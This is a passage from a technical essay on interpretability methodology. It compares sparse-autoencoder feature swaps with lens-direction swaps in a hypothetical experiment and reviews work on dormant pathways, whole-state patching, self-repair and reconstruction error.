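If the feature swap were just a stronger edit, it should have done better on both tasks. For example, if it had flipped 90% of reported answers and 40% of automatic ones, and the lens swap had flipped 60% and 10%, the feature swap would have been 30 points higher on both tasks and the interaction would be zero. In the invented results, the feature swap does better on one task and worse on the other. Converting the percentages to another scale, such as log-odds, could change the size of this interaction but not its direction.

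If each percentage came from a separate set of 200 passages, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction would be about 29 to 51 points. With eight passages per percentage, as in the published language experiment, it would be roughly −16 to 96 points. Asking 25 questions about each of eight passages wouldn't solve this problem, because answers about the same passage aren't independent.

Relative to the 4% for random directions, the full feature swap adds 31 points and the clamped remainder adds 28. About 90% of the effect therefore remains when the lens-readable part is removed and can't re-enter through the clamped coordinates. This would be good evidence that the features influence the continuation by a route the lens doesn't show. If the lens's forecast also failed on the held-out passages, and the feature information improved it, the features would meet the definition of causal structure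 that the lens misses.

That conclusion would apply only to the lens tested. A lens with a longer word list might have a direction for "the text so far is in French", and the R-lens might find a better direction in early layers. Repeating the lens swaps with these alternatives would show whether the gap exists for vocabulary lenses in general.

#### If the clamped figure is 5%

With the clamp, the remainder would then have almost no more effect than random directions. How to interpret this depends on the remainder's effect without the clamp. If the remainder flipped 30% of the automatic answers without the clamp, later layers must have used it to change the coordinates that the clamp holds fixed, which then changed the continuation. The lens would have missed an early step but shown the information later, as in the published result for two-step questions. If the remainder flipped only 5%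 even without the clamp, the effect must depend on the readable part, perhaps in combination with the remainder.

In both cases, the 40-point interaction would still be real, and SAE features would be better than the chosen lens directions for changing the continuation. But they would not have revealed a cause that the lens could not capture.

#### If the gap appears at only one dictionary size

Suppose the gap appears with a dictionary of 65,000 features but not with one of 16,000 or a million. The smallest dictionary may have merged the relevant features with others, and the largest may have split them. Researchers could test for splitting by swapping groups of related features in the largest dictionary. If swapping a group reproduces the gap, the dictionaries with 65,000 and a million features both contain the relevant information but divide it into features differently.

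If no group does, researchers should retrain the 65,000-feature dictionary with several random seeds. A gap that appears with every seed would show that a dictionary of this size captures something useful, though the claim would apply only to that SAE configuration. If the gap appears with only one seed, it would be too fragile to support any claim about the language model.

### Dormant pathways

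An edit can produce an activation that no text would produce. This is a problem when the edit gives the expected answer by a route the model doesn't normally use, but *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that not every departure from natural activations is harmful. The paper uses the term "hidden pathway" for a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations but affects behaviour after an intervention.

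In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) use a network that copies its input to demonstrate the problem. The network maps an input $x$ to the hidden vector $(x,0,x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The first coordinate varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1, and an experimenter patches in the value from an input of 5 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The hidden vector changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. The patch used variation in the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the dormant second one, so the direction only appears to represent the input.

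The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 Small. In the task, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives something to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. Patching along a direction in one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, although patching the layer's entire activation slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They consider residual-stream directions less prone to the illusion, and a direction they found there kept most of its effect in a similar check.

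Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check can also reject a faithful direction. In the copying network, the third coordinate does transmit the input. But if one removes the part of its direction that the output weights map to zero, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5.

However, that figure holds only if the shortened vector isn't rescaled. At unit length, the patch gives 5 again, and so does the corresponding part of the illusory direction. Only one direction in this small network affects the output, so the check can't separate faithful directions from illusory ones there. The check is more informative in GPT-2 Small, where the MLP layer's output has 768 dimensions.

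Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction flipped at most 4.2% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues argue that a component can make a real contribution and still flip few answers, because several components may each supply part of the same signal. The test should therefore record changes in log-odds as well as flips.

The deeper disagreement is over whether a dormant pathway is an illusion. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported one as evidence of latent causal structure. For the comparison between features and lenses, it matters whether the model uses that structure on ordinary text. If it doesn't, a feature that reveals the structure hasn't shown that the lens misses anything about how the model processes such text.

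### Whole-state patching as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose measuring what the model does at a given site by replacing the entire activation there with the one from another input. They compare the result with that of patching a single direction. Copying the whole activation involves no training, so the result doesn't depend on a direction chosen for its large effect.

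To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an edit add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In one example on Qwen2.5-0.5B, editing a DAS direction at the end of the model moved the answer about three times as far as editing the whole state did. By this approximation, editing the rest of the state would have moved the answer back by about twice the whole-state effect.

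Tanyel and Ayvaz trace much of this excess to the training objective. On the CausalGym benchmark, the published DAS scores were typically two to three times those of whole-state patching. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the whole-state effect rather than to produce ever larger effects. Summed over many sites in six models, the difference between average activations, which involves no such training, gave 0.88 times the whole-state effect, and the average gradient gave 0.93 times. But the direction halfway between these two gave 2.11 times, because it combined a direction along which activations vary with one to which the output is sensitive.

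End-to-end training and choosing the feature with the largest effect from a million candidates might both favour directions with excessive effects, though the standard SAE objective doesn't. Testing on held-out prompts wouldn't solve this, because a dormant pathway can respond just as reliably on new text.

In the invented example, researchers should therefore pair each Spanish passage with a French one of the same length in tokens and patch the whole activation at the edited positions and layers. If this flipped 45% of the continuations, the features' 35% could plausibly come from the model's normal computation. If it flipped only 3%, the feature result would need another explanation. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend the same whole-activation reference for sparse dictionaries, although the effects of SAE features don't have to add up the way those of perpendicular parts do.

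A model may use a feature even when the whole-state effect is small. Two parts of the activation may have real effects that cancel each other, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. The surrounding context can hide an effect too, so Tanyel and Ayvaz also patch the site together with one other region of the same layer and use the larger effect as their reference.

A recommended check is to repeat each edit with the later attention patterns frozen. At one verb in a film review, editing along a DAS direction had 86% of the effect on the answer that changing the whole input had, while patching the whole state had 10%. Freezing attention removed 89% of the DAS effect. Across the six models, freezing removed 58% of the amount by which the DAS effect exceeded the whole-state effect, and 10% of the whole-state effect itself.

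Freezing attention needs careful interpretation, because changes in attention are also among the effects a lens is most likely to miss. A feature that directs attention would lose its effect under the freeze even if the model used it all the time. The freeze shows whether an edit works through attention, but the whole-state comparison is better evidence of whether the model normally uses that route.

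Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in pretrained models to create cases with a known answer. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt. On a task about gender, when DAS could use pathways that showed up in individual units, they accounted for most of the effect in 81% to 100% of its successes. A test of later activity separated these cases from genuine ones with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00, provided the pathway produced unusual activity in individual units. Researchers could similarly record the normal range of each later neuron's activity and flag feature swaps that push neurons outside it. They could also plant a pathway in their own model to test whether their checks detect it.

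### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also make an edit look weaker than it is. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer often compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for individual attention heads on ordinary text. They call this self-repair and measure it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect.

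Some of this compensation comes from the final normalisation step. Removing a component often makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 while increasing the scale by 2%. The logit changes by

$$0.02\times15-1.02\times0.5=-0.21,$$

so a tiny change in scale hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though the amount varied greatly between tokens. They also found neurons that normally oppose a head's output and do so less when the head is gone.

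Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this opposition is present all along and only becomes visible after an ablation. They describe an intervention by its dose $\lambda$, which is 1 for the normal activation, 0 when it no longer distinguishes between two classes of prompt, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite class. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the answer was approximately

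$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda .$$

If a downstream component's own contribution is 1 and $\gamma$ is −2, the component contributes −1 in the normal model and 1 when the signal is absent. An ablation comparing only these two points could make it look like a backup that had switched on. Ahmad and colleagues found a reliable slope for 68 of 81 downstream directions in four models, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. They tested mainly true-or-false questions, so compensation could work differently when a model is continuing ordinary text.

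In the invented example, later components might compensate more strongly for the lens swap than for the feature swap. The lens's 5% would then understate the role of its direction, creating a false gap between the two methods. Researchers should therefore swap directions at several strengths, from no change to the natural value for the other language, instead of relying on complete removal. Setting an activation to zero can change it by a different amount on every prompt, and some of those changes are well outside the normal range.

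Researchers should also repeat the swaps with the final normalisation fixed at its original scale, as Rushing and Nanda suggest for ablations. Path patching, which edits only the input that a chosen later component receives, would help locate any remaining compensation. But blocking every later response would remove the indirect effects that the test is meant to detect, so researchers should report these results alongside those from the unrestricted swaps.

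### Reconstruction error

If feature swaps don't change the continuation, the relevant direction may be in the reconstruction error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds that a linear map of the original activation can predict a large part of this error, and that the sizes of a small SAE's errors predict which tokens a larger SAE will reconstruct poorly. Searches for the missing direction with different dictionary sizes are therefore not fully independent, because the dictionaries may fail on the same tokens.

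Whole-state patching can be used to check whether the dictionary leaves out information that affects the continuation. The difference between a Spanish passage's activation and a French one's is the difference in their reconstructions plus the difference in their errors, and the experimenter can patch each separately. If patching the error difference alone changes the continuation, the dictionary has left out such information. The experimenter can then apply the lens to the error difference to see whether it can be used to identify what is missing.
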